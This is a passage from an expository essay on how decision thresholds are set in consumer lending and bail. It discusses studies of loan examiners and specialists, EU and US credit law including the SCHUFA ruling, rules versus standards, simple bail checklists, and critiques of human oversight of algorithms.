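
### How a lender's targets shape its examiners' decisions

Staff who approve loans may not apply the lender's own profit threshold. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studies a high-cost lender in the UK whose examiners decided on the spot whether to accept each applicant. The examiners could not change the size of the loan, the interest rate or the repayment schedule, so they could act on their view of an applicant's risk only by approving or refusing the loan.

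The lender judged its examiners by a short-term measure of default, though it cared about long-term profit. The two differ most for borrowers with irregular incomes. One borrower might miss an early payment, catch up and later borrow again, while another pays on time and never returns. An examiner who wants a good record will prefer the second borrower, even if the first would earn the lender more.

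To test whether examiners held some groups to a stricter standard, the researchers compared how profitable the applicants who were only just approved were in each group. Average profits cannot show this, because one group may contain more people who are obviously good borrowers. The lender assigned first-time applicants to examiners of the same nationality by rotation, which was close to random, so the researchers could compare lenient examiners with strict ones. Suppose a strict examiner approves 60 of 100 immigrants, who earn the lender £18,000, while a lenient one approves 70 of 100 similar applicants, who earn it £23,000. The extra ten people earn the lender an average of £500 each. If the same calculation for native-born applicants gives £100, examiners are refusing immigrants who would be more profitable than some of the native-born applicants they approve.

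The researchers found such a gap. Immigrants at the margin of approval brought in £570 more in long-term profit than native-born applicants at the margin, or nearly four times as much. Older applicants at the margin brought in £347 more than younger ones. The researchers detected no difference between men and women.

The evidence fits an effort to minimise early defaults better than it fits prejudice or false stereotypes, although either of those could produce such gaps. The gaps disappeared when the researchers used the short-term default measure instead of profit, and the examiners' choices closely matched a rule for minimising early defaults. Immigrants and older people were more likely to default early than other applicants who would bring in the same long-term profit, so a target based on early default worked against them even if an examiner disliked neither group.

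Whoever chose that target largely set the threshold. The examiners had formal discretion over every application, but the lender had given them a reason to avoid early missed payments above all. Training them to recognise their own prejudices would probably have done little to change that incentive.

The researchers estimated that using a model to predict long-term profit would have earned the lender about 61% more per applicant on marginal decisions and over 21% more across all applicants. It would also have removed the bias as they measured it. These estimates are simulations from one lender's records, and they count only the lender's profit. The extra £570 came from borrowers' payments on expensive loans, so that figure does not show that refusing those immigrants made them worse off.

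Other incentives can make lenders too lenient. Dobbie and colleagues cite research finding that the resale of subprime mortgages before the financial crisis gave lenders less reason to screen borrowers carefully. They also cite studies in which rewarding loan staff for volume led to more defaults.

### Choosing what a loan officer sees

A lender can also influence its staff by how it presents a prediction. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with 149 US loan specialists, who averaged 12 years' experience. Each specialist did ten practice cases and then approved or refused 50 more loan applications. The applications were simplified versions of real ones from Home Credit, a multinational lender whose records showed who had later repaid on time.

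The researchers trained a model on about 300,000 Home Credit applicants to estimate the probability of repayment, so a high probability favored the applicant. Every specialist worked under five conditions in random order, with ten applications in each. In one condition they saw only the application, and in another they also saw the model's probability. In the other three they saw the application and were told whether the probability was above or below a cutoff of 30%, 50% or 70%.

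| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The model's probability | 70% |
| Whether it was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 67% |

Approving everyone would have been correct 66% of the time, and following the model exactly with a 50% threshold would have been correct 82%. The message with the 50% threshold closed about a third of the gap between seeing the probability and following the model exactly. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the message than with the probability.

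People did better with less information because they gave too much weight to their own reading of the application, although the model had already used everything in it. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 58% chance of repaying. A specialist who sees that number might lower it to 48% because she dislikes how recently the applicant changed jobs, and refuse the loan. If she sees only "above 50%", which could also mean 70% or 90%, her estimate may stay above 50% after the same adjustment.

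The position of the cut affects the decision in a similar way. An applicant with a 60% chance of repaying gets a "yes" message with the 50% cut and a "no" with the 70% cut. As the cut rose, the specialists approved more of the applicants who got a "yes" and more of those who got a "no", which makes sense because missing a higher cut is weaker evidence against someone. But they could only partly allow for the cut, since the message didn't show whether an applicant had missed it by one point or by forty.

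The 50% cutoff was right only because of how the researchers paid the specialists. They earned 10 cents for each correct decision, whether it was an approval or a refusal, so the two errors were equally bad. Most of them approved applicants they thought more likely than not to repay. For the bank described earlier, which gains $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $6,000 on a default, the right cutoff is about 86%. With a 50% cutoff, its software would recommend approving an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying, and such loans would lose the bank $1,800 on average.

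When the researchers asked specialists to choose their own threshold, many picked one above 50%. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that this is because loan staff learn to look for clearly good applicants. The specialists may also have been used to jobs in which a default costs much more than a lost customer.

Dreyfuss and Hoong assume that the designer and the loan officer want the same thing. If they don't, the method gives the designer a lot of power. A loan officer who minds refusing good borrowers more than her bank does could apply her own threshold if she saw a probability, but with a yes-or-no message she has only the bank's threshold. The bank has told her nothing false, and she still signs the decision. The researchers also estimate that tailoring the threshold to each specialist would improve accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points on average. A bank could use the same technique to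 get more approvals from cautious staff.

These decisions were hypothetical, and Home Credit had already lent to all the applicants. The specialists also had no information that the model lacked. A loan officer who did, such as one who had learned that an applicant's employer was about to close, would lose more from seeing only a coarse message. The result may not hold for other tasks either, since another study that Dreyfuss and Hoong describe found no benefit from coarser predictions when online participants checked facts.

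### When producing a score counts as deciding

Companies that sell scores often say they only supply information and their customers make the decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU considered that claim in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to pay what they owe and sells those estimates to banks and other businesses.

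After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

The central issue in the case was Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the law treats only the bank as the decision-maker, and someone at the bank approves the refusal, Article 22 may never apply.

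The regulation does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The calculation was fully automated, since SCHUFA's software performed it. It also affected the applicant significantly, since a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, according to the German court that referred the case. Producing a score therefore meets all three parts of the test and is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

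The court also gave a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, splitting prediction and decision between two companies would let both avoid the rules. An applicant could not demand an explanation from the scoring company, which would not officially have decided anything. She could demand one from the bank, but the bank generally wouldn't know how the score worked.

Under the ruling, a company in SCHUFA's position may still produce credit scores if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Safeguards also apply, including the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The case then went back to the German court. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, that court had to establish whether the score had played a determining role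 in this refusal and whether an exception applied.

The court's reasoning depends on what banks do with the score, so it is compatible with Scantamburlo and colleagues' view that a prediction has an impact only through a decision rule. But the court draws a different conclusion about responsibility. Suppose a scoring company estimates that an applicant has an 88% chance of repaying. One bank requires 90% and refuses her, while another requires 80% and approves her. The company chose neither threshold, but if both banks rely heavily on the score, then on the court's reasoning the company has made an automated decision about her.

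This seems a reasonable way to ensure that somebody has to explain the score, but it is less good at identifying who chose the threshold. An employee of the scoring company can correct a wrong address or a debt that belongs to someone else, but cannot make the first bank accept 88%. The company's legal position also depends on how its customers use the score. If a third bank treated it as one minor factor among many, the same calculation might not count as a decision.

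### What a refused applicant can find out

A later case from Austria dealt with how much a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too poor. According to the judgment on BAILII, a free legal database, the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The company also told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts "equal weighting", which did little to explain the refusal.

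*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the ruling, says that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used, and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

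The company cannot refuse access just because trade secrets are involved. It has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A national law that excludes access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austria's did, conflicts with the GDPR.

Explaining what would have changed the result requires knowing the threshold as well as the score. Suppose the customer has 56 points, and two more years at the same address would have given her 61. The scoring company can tell her that, but it may not know whether 61 points would have got her the phone, because the operator sets the threshold. Two more years would have been enough if the operator requires 60 points, but not if it requires 75. A full explanation may therefore have to come from both companies.

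### The lender's duties under newer EU law

Under Article 18 of Directive 2023/2225, the EU's new consumer credit law, a lender that uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether someone can repay must provide human intervention if the applicant requests it. The applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. National rules that implement the directive apply from 20 November 2026.

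This right is wider than the one in Article 22 of the GDPR in that it applies when the assessment "involves" automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. A lender therefore can't avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. It is narrower in that the directive generally does not cover mortgages or loans above €100,000. The right also does not require the reviewer to use a different threshold. If the bank's limit is a 10% risk and the applicant's risk really is 12%, a careful review may end in the same refusal.

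The directive also limits the threshold itself. Lenders must assess applicants in the consumer's interest, to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt, and may lend only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations of the agreement. The high-cost lender in the earlier example could not justify its 43% threshold by profit alone. But the directive does not specify how likely repayment must be, so the lender or a national regulator still sets the number.

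The EU's AI Act treats AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The developer has to manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. A lender that uses the system has to assign competent staff to oversee it, assess its effects on fundamental rights, and tell applicants that it is using the system to make or help make decisions about them. An applicant can ask the lender to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects her.

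These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendments came into force. The high-risk duties now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. For about a year after the consumer credit rules start to apply, applicants will therefore have the right to a human review, but the system under review will not yet have to meet the AI Act's requirements.

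In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR to let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could make it. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), a paper from a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Later, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the change. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, was discussing a second compromise text in April 2026. Unless the Council and the European Parliament agree on a change, Article 22 keeps the wording that the court interpreted in the SCHUFA case.

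### Reasons for refusal in the United States

US law treats the lender as the decision-maker, which is nearly the opposite of the SCHUFA ruling. When a lender refuses someone because of a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to tell the applicant that the credit bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. The lender must also disclose any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered it. The bureau must still correct errors in its records.

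The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the lender to give its reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the law, the lender must tell an applicant the main reasons, such as too much debt for her income, and not just that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Using a complicated model does not excuse the lender from this duty. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, has said that advanced technology does not exempt lenders from the law.

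But the official commentary on the regulation does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that three years would have been enough. She learns which facts hurt her application but not where the threshold is, as with Fannie Mae's new standard. The court in the Austrian case went further, suggesting that a company might say how far different data would have changed the result.

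Lenders have legal reasons to keep a person involved. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that a fully automated refusal is harder to explain and defend if a regulator or applicant challenges it. They give the example of Wells Fargo, which faces a class action claiming that its Enhanced Credit Score discriminates. The bank says the score only sorts applications by risk, so that more experienced staff handle the harder ones. SCHUFA's defence was similar, but Wells Fargo both produces the score and makes the loan. In both cases, it matters how often staff depart from what the score suggests and whether being classed as high-risk makes a refusal more likely.

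### Neutral rules with unequal effects

A lender can harm one racial group more than another without using race or intending to discriminate. US lawyers call this disparate impact. Under the traditional test, the challenger must first show that a neutral policy harms a protected group much more than others. The lender then has to show that the policy serves a legitimate business need, and can still lose if a less discriminatory policy would meet that need. The test can apply to a model's inputs, a cutoff score, or a simple rule that involves no prediction.

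In 2025, the federal government moved to stop using this test. An executive order in April told agencies to give up disparate-impact enforcement as far as the law allows. In July, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the test from Regulation B and stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. But an agency cannot remove the test everywhere, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring these claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and states can enforce their own laws.

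In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that one of Earnest's models used the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college. This could count against Black and Hispanic applicants, who were more likely to have attended colleges with high default rates. Two graduates with the same income, debts and repayment history could get different results because of how other borrowers from their colleges had repaid.

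The state also objected to what it called a "knockout rule". It alleged that until 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card (US permanent residence). Because such a rule doesn't use a risk score, it excludes a doctor with a 1% risk of default as well as someone with a 40% risk, and a more accurate model would not help the doctor.

Regulators who look only at models can easily miss knockout rules. The EU's AI Act might not cover a knockout rule used on its own, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply if nobody reviewed the refusals, because it covers automated decisions of any kind that use personal data.

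Massachusetts also alleged that Earnest gave some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusing them. The company agreed to test its models for unfair results and to adopt written policies for overseeing them. It did not admit wrongdoing, and because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled on whether using the college default rate or the knockout rule was illegal.

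## Fixing the rule in advance or judging case by case

Lenders and judges both have to make a value judgment about how bad each kind of error is. A lender that automatically refuses everyone without a green card makes it before anyone applies, while a Kentucky judge who hears about a defendant over the phone makes it in a few minutes, based on the facts of the case. There are reasons to make the judgment at either time.

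### Judging before or after the prediction

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) drop economists' usual assumption that a decision-maker already knows how good or bad each result would be. They use "judgment" narrowly, to mean finding out what an action is worth in a given situation. In their model, only people can do this, and it takes time or effort.

Suppose a county can either give a defendant standard supervision, which does 10 units of good whatever his situation, or send him to a residential programme. He misses court either because he drinks or because he has nowhere to live, and the two situations are equally common. In each situation, the programme does either 16 units of good or none, depending on whether its benefits justify the loss of liberty. Nobody has worked out whether they do, so the county treats both answers as equally likely. Working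 out the answer for one situation takes effort equal to a loss of 1 unit of good.

| What the county does | Average good, minus the cost of thinking |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone standard supervision | 10 |
| Learns the defendant's situation but doesn't think about the programme | 10 |
| Thinks through both situations, then learns which one applies | 11 |
| Learns which situation applies, then thinks through only that one | 12 |

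In the second row, the prediction doesn't change the county's choice. As far as the county knows, the programme is still worth only 8 units on average, so it sticks with standard supervision. The last row does best because the county thinks through only the situation that arises. With 20 equally common situations, thinking through all of them for one defendant would take 20 units of effort, more than the 13 units of good that the best choices would do on average. Waiting to see which situation arises would still leave 12 units.

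The model's predictions identify the situation exactly, whereas a risk score leaves a court unsure what the defendant will do. Leaving the value judgment until a case arises can still save effort. A judge who counts every detention as a harm and sees a 2% risk only has to ask whether preventing one crime is worth 50 detentions. She can answer that without knowing whether the most she would accept is four or six. A written rule needs a more precise answer because it will also apply to people with risks of 18% and 24%, who would be released under a limit of four and detained under a limit of six.

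The model also assumes that a decision-maker starts again with every case. This makes advance planning look worse than it is for a court that sees the same situation every week. If the county in the example had 1,000 such defendants, thinking through both situations once would take 2 units in total, compared with 1,000 if judges thought each case through from the beginning.

### When a rule repays the cost of writing it

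*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) compares rules, whose content the lawmaker settles in advance, with standards, whose content someone works out afterwards. "Refuse any loan with a default risk above 14.3%" is a rule, while "lend responsibly" is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write than standards but less to apply. A rule has to be written only once, so the case for having one is stronger the more often a situation comes up.

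Suppose a bank spends $50,000 developing a rule for car loans, and the rule saves $40 of staff time on each application. The bank recovers the cost after 1,250 applications, which takes less than a month if it receives 20,000 a year. Suppose instead that a defendant asks to leave the state before trial to look after a dying parent. A fair rule for such requests might cost $5,000 to write and save $200 per hearing. If the court gets two requests a year, it will need more than twelve years to recover the cost, so it would do better to let a judge decide each request.

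A rule fixed in advance also saves applicants and defendants effort. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to act on a law when they can easily work out what it requires. A borrower could act on Fannie Mae's old minimum credit score much more easily than on an instruction to be a good risk.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, came to apply a rule to some misdemeanour cases and a standard to others after a federal lawsuit over bail. For most misdemeanours, a court order requires prompt release and leaves no discretion. A set of more serious misdemeanours goes to a hearing, where a magistrate may require money up front only on "clear and convincing evidence" that the person is a flight risk or a danger to the public. The order doesn't specify how high the risk must be.

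The county seems to have kept discretion for these cases because more is at stake in them. Frequency alone doesn't explain where it drew this line, since it holds tens of thousands of these hearings a year, easily enough to justify a more detailed rule. High stakes may be a good reason for discretion, but they are a different reason from rarity, because an assault charge can be routine and a shoplifting charge can involve very unusual facts.

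Agrawal and colleagues speculate that decisions could be divided into three groups. People would write rules for the most common situations, because they know what to do in them. They would judge less common situations as they arose, provided those situations could be reliably predicted. Situations that nobody can predict would get a default action, which a machine could also carry out. The hardest cases might therefore be easy to automate, because nobody knows how to do better than the default.

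That last step is uncomfortable in bail, because someone has to decide in advance whether to release or detain a defendant when nobody can say anything useful about his risk. Either default is easy to program, but the choice matters a great deal to him. Kentucky's automatic release programme avoided the choice by sending every defendant outside its rule to a judge.

Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when someone fills in its content. A county could write a matrix with a hundred cells and twenty exceptions, while a judge with full discretion might simply set money bail for anyone who has missed a hearing. Critics often say that rules are crude compared with judges, but showing that an existing rule is too simple doesn't show that a judge will do better.

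### Two facts and a cutoff

A very simple rule can do well. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) studied 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences in a large US city where judges could legally consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court. They fitted a statistical model that used two facts, then rescaled and rounded its weights to make a checklist a judge could add up mentally.

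| Age | Points | Earlier missed hearings | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

One of the tested rules releases defendants on their own recognizance if they have fewer than 10.5 points and sets bail for everyone else. Owen, the invented defendant charged with shoplifting, is 30 and has missed one hearing, so he has 10 points and is released. If he were 22, he would have 12 points and face bail.

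The researchers estimated that this rule would release 84% of defendants without bail, compared with 69% under the judges, and that the share who missed court would rise from 13.3% to 13.6%. For every 1,000 defendants, that is 150 fewer bail orders and three more missed court dates. A county should prefer the rule unless it thinks one missed court date is at least as bad as 50 bail orders. The checklist did almost as well as a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that used 64 facts about each case.

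Much of the gain comes from consistency. Some judges released more than 90% of defendants without bail, and others only 50%. Together, the judges released about half of the young defendants who had missed four or more hearings and about half of the older defendants who had missed one. When missed court dates are the only legal concern, it is hard to think of a way of weighing them against detention that would justify treating those two groups alike.

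Because of the selective labels problem, these figures depend partly on outcomes estimated from similar defendants. Jung and colleagues report that their conclusions held up when they allowed for differences missing from the records, but no court had used the rule.

The checklist also lets people debate the value judgment, because the points estimate risk and the cutoff of 10.5 is a separate choice. A public defender who thinks too many people face bail can ask the county to raise the cutoff and estimate how many more missed hearings would result. She can't do this when the decisions are up to 23 judges who have never stated their thresholds.

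A written rule is also easier to test for discrimination. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) argue in *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* that an algorithm has to be far more specific than a human decision usually is, which lets outsiders examine the decision in more ways. For example, an auditor can change one fact about Owen and run the rule again, whereas a judge may not know what she would have done had Owen been white.

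The strongest objection to fixing the rule in advance is that a fixed rule applies the same mistake to every case. If a county sets its cutoff too low, every defendant just above it faces bail needlessly, whereas under discretion some of them would find a lenient judge. But the county can quickly correct a bad cutoff for everyone if somebody notices it. Whether anybody does depends more on politics than on the rule, and Mayson found little political debate about cutoffs in the recent bail reform movement.

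### How rule-like discretion already is

People who defend discretion usually imagine a judge who responds to the individual in front of her. Manchanda and colleagues tested how well simple formulas could reproduce the hearing decisions of 21 Harris County magistrates in 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025. In each case, the magistrate either granted or refused a personal bond, which requires no money up front.

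For each magistrate, the researchers looked for every small decision tree that matched her decisions about as well as the best one. They set aside the cases where none of these trees matched her decision, about 18% of the total, and fitted a new tree to the rest. Each new tree used at most five yes-or-no questions in a row, about matters such as age, pending cases and earlier warrants. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions.

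The trees' accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because it was measured after removing cases they got wrong. If a tree matches 85% of the decisions left after removing 18%, it accounts for only about 70% of the whole. The magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so a rule of always refusing would have matched most decisions. The researchers did adjust for this imbalance, and several trees predicted both grants and refusals well. It seems that many of the magistrates followed recognisable patterns in most cases, and that some didn't.

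The patterns differed from one magistrate to another. In similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed about 55% of the time. The unrecorded differences that probably existed between some of these cases don't easily explain the gap, because they would also lower a magistrate's agreement with herself. The formulas for one pair of magistrates gave opposite answers in 94% of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger.

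The treatment of a young defendant in Harris County may therefore depend on which magistrate hears the case. One magistrate might believe that youth calls for leniency, and another that it signals danger. Each is applying an unwritten rule that she doesn't have to defend, and each may think she is simply looking at the case. The county could debate the question once, in public, and then either adopt a rule about age or explicitly leave age to the magistrates.

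Automation doesn't guarantee a stated threshold. If a court asks a language model for bail verdicts, as the Dane County researchers did with Llama 3, and doesn't supply a cost ratio, the verdicts will still follow some threshold. The court can estimate that threshold only by running many cases. It can also rerun the same case with one fact changed, which it can't do with a judge. But a new version of the model, or different wording in the question, might move the threshold without anyone deciding to move it.

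### Facts the model never saw

The best-known argument for letting people depart from a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who mostly favored formulas. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, he describes an equation that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. If we then learn that the professor has just broken his leg, any sensible person would disregard the prediction, because the equation doesn't account for broken legs.

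Manchanda and colleagues read the paperwork for 100 of the Harris County cases that their trees couldn't match. They traced every mismatch to an error on a form, a record from another county, or a detail that the magistrate knew but the database lacked. In one case, the database showed a missed hearing, but the defendant said he had been in custody somewhere else at the time, and the magistrate released him.

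In another pair of cases, two men faced the same class of family assault charge. According to the magistrate's notes, one had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle, and the other had punched his wife several times and hit their three-month-old child. The magistrate granted the first man a personal bond and refused the second. The researchers call cases like these noise because they prevent a model from learning a judge's usual pattern, but they are some of the most important cases in the study for deciding whether to keep judges.

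Meehl himself replied that people see broken legs everywhere. A broken leg is a fact that anyone can check and that almost settles the question, unlike a judge's feeling that a defendant seems sincere. Suppose a rule gets 80% of ordinary cases right, and 20 cases in every 1,000 contain a real exception that makes it wrong. A judge who spots all 20 corrects 20 mistakes. But each time she overrides the rule in an ordinary case, she has an 80% chance of making a right decision wrong and a 20% chance of making a wrong one right, an average net loss of 0.6 correct decisions. If she imagines exceptions in more than 33 ordinary cases, she does more harm than good, even though she caught every real exception. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic study lost more than they gained by overriding the rule.

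A county can narrow the problem by allowing overrides only for facts that somebody can verify, or by adding common exceptions to the rule. It could easily stop counting hearings a defendant missed while in custody. Accounting for the severity of an assault is harder, because the county would have to define grades of violence and get police to record them. No list will cover everything, so there is a strong case for leaving judges some power to override the rule, but that is not a reason to let them disagree with it about ordinary cases.

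### Individual treatment, mercy and numbers

Some people object to rules even when the facts are complete. They feel that a defendant has a right to a decision about himself, and a score describes people who resemble him. But a judge who thinks he will probably flee is also relying on what other people have done. Without that knowledge, she would have no reason to think that a missed hearing or a pending charge made him more likely to flee.

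The objection is stronger as a claim about procedure. A person facing jail should be able to hear the reasons, correct the record and get an answer to his arguments. Under a fixed rule he can still have a hearing on the facts, but not on the threshold, because the county set it before he arrived. People disagree about whether he is entitled to a hearing on the threshold too. We don't usually think a driver has a right to argue that the speed limit should have been higher for him, but the driver isn't facing two months in jail because of a prediction.

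Mercy is harder to fit into a rule. Imagine a defendant whose risk is well above the threshold and whose daughter has a few weeks to live. A judge might release him while accepting both the score and the county's cost ratio. The county could write an exception for defendants with dying children, but then it would need one for dying parents, and perhaps for close friends. It could not list in advance everything that might move a decent person. And once the rule includes the exception, the defendant is owed his release, which is not quite what we mean by mercy.

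But judges show mercy unevenly. If one judge would release this man and another would not, whether he gets his last weeks with his daughter depends on which judge hears his case. Discretion also lets judges be harsher than the rule, and Kentucky's judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. One partial solution is to let judges be more lenient than the rule but not harsher. They could still show mercy to some groups more readily than others, but no defendant would be treated more harshly than under the rule alone.

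A judge has to decide whom to jail, and the risks at which she jails people imply an exchange rate between a defendant's freedom and a stranger's safety. This is true even if, as others argue, no correct rate exists. If she doesn't state the rate she uses, it still affects her decisions but is harder to see.

I find the worry more convincing as an objection to fixing the rule too early. A committee that has never met the defendants may choose a 25% cutoff because it sounds reasonable, then be appalled at what it does to a particular family. Judges often discover what they think by deciding cases. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that more human judgment may create chances to study it and turn it into a program. For an unfamiliar kind of case, a court could let judges decide for a year, publish their reasons, and then write a rule based on what they learned. The court would also have to look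 at the outcomes, or it might turn the judges' shared mistakes into policy.

### A score that may inform but not determine

Many courts and legislatures try to combine the two approaches by using a score and keeping a human in charge. The leading American case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016 and which concerned sentencing rather than bail. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, rated him high risk. The trial judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison.

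Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because its method was a trade secret, that the score described a group and not him, and that it improperly took account of his sex. The court rejected his appeal but limited how judges could use such scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The report containing the score must also carry warnings, including that the score rests on group data and that some studies have raised concerns about how such tools classify minority offenders.

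It is unclear what a score may do under this test. Suppose a judge would have given 100 offenders probation, but after seeing their scores she sends ten of them to prison. The score determined the result in those ten cases, in the ordinary sense that the offenders would otherwise have received probation. If scores never change a result, there is little point in showing them to her. The court may have meant only that a score can't be sufficient by itself. That limit is sensible, but it mostly governs how a judge explains her decision. She can nearly always find other reasons for a sentence, and she may not know whether they would have persuaded her without the score. In Loomis's case, the trial judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence anyway.

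Ben Green, who ran the earlier experiments on how scores change people's decisions, criticizes human oversight more broadly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. These policies may ban fully automated decisions, protect the right to override the algorithm, or require "meaningful" human involvement. They all depend on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong, and Green argues that the evidence shows people can't do this reliably. He says they follow bad advice, reject good advice and introduce their own biases.

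Green thinks policies that require human oversight of algorithms are worse than useless, because a promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend. When the tool fails, the vendor can say the tool only gave advice, and the agency can blame the judge or caseworker who was supposed to catch the mistake. He would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that one is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

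Green's argument is persuasive about a judge who receives a score, a few minutes and an instruction to use her discretion. Nobody has told her whether to correct the facts, improve the prediction or apply a different threshold, and the evidence that she can improve the prediction is poor. The argument is less persuasive as a case against all review. The Harris County magistrate who learned that a defendant had missed court because he was in custody needed only to notice that one fact was misleading, which he could do without being better than a model at weighing 64 facts.

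A county that took Green seriously might therefore give its judges a narrower job. They could check the record, look for verifiable facts that the score leaves out, and state in writing which fact justified an override. A judge who thought the threshold was too harsh would tell the people who set it. This would be easier to test than a general duty of oversight, because the county could check how often the stated facts were true and track what the released defendants did. The same approach would suit the human reviews that EU lenders must offer.
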